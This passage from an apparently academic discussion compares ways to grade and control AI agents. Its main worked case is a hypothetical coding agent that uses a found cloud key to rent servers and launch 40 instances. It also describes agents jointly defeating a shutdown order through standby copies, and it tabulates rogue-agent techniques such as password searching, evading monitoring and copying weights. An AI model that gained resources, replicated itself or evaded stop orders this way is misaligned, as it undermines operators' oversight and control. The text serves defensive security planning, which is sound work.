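Grading by reachable resources is meant to avoid the delay by counting resources before the agent gains them. The assessor starts with the agent's affordances at launch, adds everything those could give it, and repeats this with each addition until nothing new appears. For example, an agent with access to a code repository might find a cloud key there, use it to rent servers, and run more instances of itself on them. The key, servers and instances all count from launch, provided the model is capable enough to obtain and use them.

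Stix and colleagues count resources in a similar way when they describe a "state of vulnerability". In this state, an AI system has enough access and capability to cause loss of control, or could acquire enough by itself, and only a catalyst is missing, either misalignment or an ordinary malfunction. People might create this state by giving a system broad access, or the system might create it by getting around its limits.

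The phrase "could acquire" makes the idea useful for grading. A cloud key in the repository counts even if the agent never opens the file, so the grade doesn't have to rise when the agent finds it. But the state of vulnerability is a yes-or-no condition that concerns very serious harm, and the coding agent probably wouldn't meet it even with the key. Stix and colleagues also give no amounts and don't specify how quickly a system must be able to acquire what it lacks.

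*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) uses a similar rule to decide who should have access to an AI system. The highest of its five autonomy levels covers systems that can acquire resources, start subagents or modify their own deployment. The two highest levels push a system towards the most restricted tier, even if its measured capability alone would put it in a less restricted one. The coding agent already fits the top level, read literally, because it can start 16 subagents. An agent with a bank account and an open internet connection would get the same level, so a defender would also need to know the amount of resources each system has.

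The main objection to grading by reachable resources is that the grade would depend on the defender's environment as well as the actor. Two identical agents at different companies would get different grades if only one company had left a key in its repository. The grade would also be circular as a guide to protection, because better defences would lower it. RAND instead defines the attacker first and then asks which defences are enough.

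Other agents are part of that environment too. In *Compute-Sovereignty Capture*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) describe a hypothetical computing centre where five AI agents have separate duties and a lawful authority has ordered one job to stop. No agent can restart the job alone. However, the scheduling agent can mark the job as critical and create a standby copy that the order doesn't cover, and the continuity agent can then start the copy. Of the 31 possible groups of one or more agents, 10 can defeat the order.

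If a standby copy remains from an earlier episode, the continuity agent can restart the job without help. What it can reach therefore depends on what other agents are permitted to do and what they have already left behind. Sahoo and Shenk derived these results by hand for agents with fixed rules, so the results show what a set of permissions allows, not what real models would do. They also prove that a group can reach exactly what one agent with all the group's permissions could reach, provided the rules don't depend on who acts. A grader should therefore assess instances as a group if they share accounts and files.

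The objection is correct, but it matters less when the agent is an insider, because an insider's starting grade already depends on its access to a particular target. A grade by reachable resources also depends on the money and labour the agent can reach in that setting. The grade then describes a deployment, so it is not a sound basis for comparing models or predicting what the same agent could do elsewhere.

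Finding everything an agent can reach is harder. Hsu and colleagues note that institutions with a mix of old systems may be unable to list every tool an agent can use. If an agent has an open internet connection and a strong model, the list might have no clear end, and the assessor would have to give almost every such agent the highest grade.

An operator can instead set a ceiling on what agents can do and enforce it in software. Hsu and colleagues propose this for platforms on which a company's staff build many agents. The platform's profile would state the most that any session could do, and the software would make other kinds of action impossible, not just forbidden. If one session exceeded the ceiling, the profile would be void for every agent on the platform. This penalty is severe but appropriate because the other agents rely on the same controls.

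### No grade at launch

A defender can also ask what access each attack would require, instead of grading the agent. A threat matrix for loss of control lists techniques that a rogue agent might use, such as searching for passwords, avoiding monitoring or copying itself. The matrix doesn't assume that the agent starts with particular tools or permissions. Each technique applies only if the agent has the access it requires.

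These entries illustrate the method:

| Technique | Access it needs | Possible control |
|---|---|---|
| Search for passwords | Permission to read files | Remove passwords and keys from the files |
| Rent servers | A cloud account or key | Require a person's approval |
| Start more instances | A model account, or weights and hardware | Set a fixed limit |
| Copy the model's weights | Access to the weights and a route out | Limit how much data can leave |

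RAND's scores estimate how feasible a technique is for a whole category of attacker. The matrix uses a condition instead of a category, and that condition remains true when the agent's resources change. If an agent obtains a cloud key, it can then try to rent servers, and the defender already knows which control applies.

The same approach can work for single actions. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a risk score for each tool call, based on the action, the resource it affects, possible outside influence on the agent, who delegated the authority, and any departure from the agent's usual behaviour. A high score might lead to extra logging or a request for approval. The score must not override fixed prohibitions, such as a ban on sending personal data outside the company without explicit approval.

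Without a grade, however, the defender has no summary of how much protection the agent requires. A company with 200 agents and a small security team can't use the matrix alone to decide which to review first. Although there is no grade to revise, somebody still has to keep a current list of each agent's access to know which techniques apply. The matrix also can't include techniques that nobody has thought of.

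### A coding agent over 24 hours

A hypothetical deployment of the coding agent shows how the four methods differ. The agent works in a company's repository for 24 hours, with $500 for tokens and hosting. At hour six, it finds a key to the company's cloud account in an old file. The key allows up to $50,000 of spending on servers and model use. At hour eight, the agent uses the key to start 40 instances. At hour fourteen, the company cancels the key and shuts down the servers.

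The grades below treat RAND's definitions as upper limits, so anything above an OC2 limit counts as OC3. Agent work costs $11 an hour, roughly the rate in the Zero Energy test. At that price, the original $500 buys about 45 hours of work, slightly more than the OC1 limit. In the remaining 16 hours, forty instances could do 640 hours of work, or 80 eight-hour days, which exceeds the OC2 limit.

The table is based on three assumptions: an assessor redraws the resource profile at every step, the assessor grading reachable resources found the key before launch, and nobody acts on the recommended decisions until hour 14. If someone acted earlier, the later steps might never happen.

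| Method | Entry | Launch | Hour 6: key found | Hour 8: 40 instances | Hour 14: key cancelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resource profile | Grade | Insider access; OC2 labour; no free money | Adds OC3 money, for cloud services only | Labour rises to OC3 | Same as at launch |
| | Decision | Have people approve code changes | Cancel the key | Shut down the new servers | Let the agent resume |
| Dated grade | Grade | OC3 as an insider, until a trigger | Void: new credential | Void: more instances | Void until someone regrades the agent |
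| | Decision | Start the run | Pause the agent | Stop every instance | Review the instances' work |
| Reachable resources | Grade | Insider access; OC3 money and labour | Unchanged | Unchanged | Lower, if no other key is within reach |
| | Decision | Remove the key before launch | Nothing new | Nothing new | Search for other keys |
| No starting grade | Available techniques | Change code; search files | Also rent servers | Also work outside the monitored machine | Can no longer rent servers with this key |
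| | Decision | Scan the files for keys | Require approval for new servers | Cut the new servers off from company systems | Replace any passwords the instances could read |

A grader who used a single tier would assign OC3 at every step, even after the agent gained $50,000 and 40 instances, because it was an insider from the start. A dated grade therefore needs a supporting profile. Toh and Jain's scale would also keep the agent at its top autonomy level throughout, since it could already start subagents at launch. Zheng and colleagues' two ratings would stay the same too, because the model hadn't changed and nobody had authorized it to use the key.

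The grade by reachable resources leads to the easiest step, which is to delete one key before the run. The matrix leads to the same step because it prompts a scan for keys in any files the agent can read. Both schemes depend on somebody finding the key. If the assessor overlooked it, the grade by reachable resources would match the launch profile and would give no warning later.

The dated grade might also work less well than the table suggests. Opening a file is normal for a coding agent, so the "new credential" trigger would fire at hour 6 only if software looked for keys in what the agent read. Otherwise, the first visible sign would probably be the new instances at hour 8. A spending alert set at the $50,000 limit would come too late to help, because 40 instances would need almost 114 hours to spend that much and would have spent only about $2,640 by hour 14.

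The most misleading entry is the resource profile at hour 14, which seems to justify letting the agent continue because its money and labour are back at their launch values. By then, the instances have done 240 hours of work with access to the company's cloud account. They might have changed code, copied other passwords or opened accounts elsewhere, and cancelling the key would undo none of that. Somebody has to review this work, equivalent to 30 working days, before the company can give the agent a new grade.
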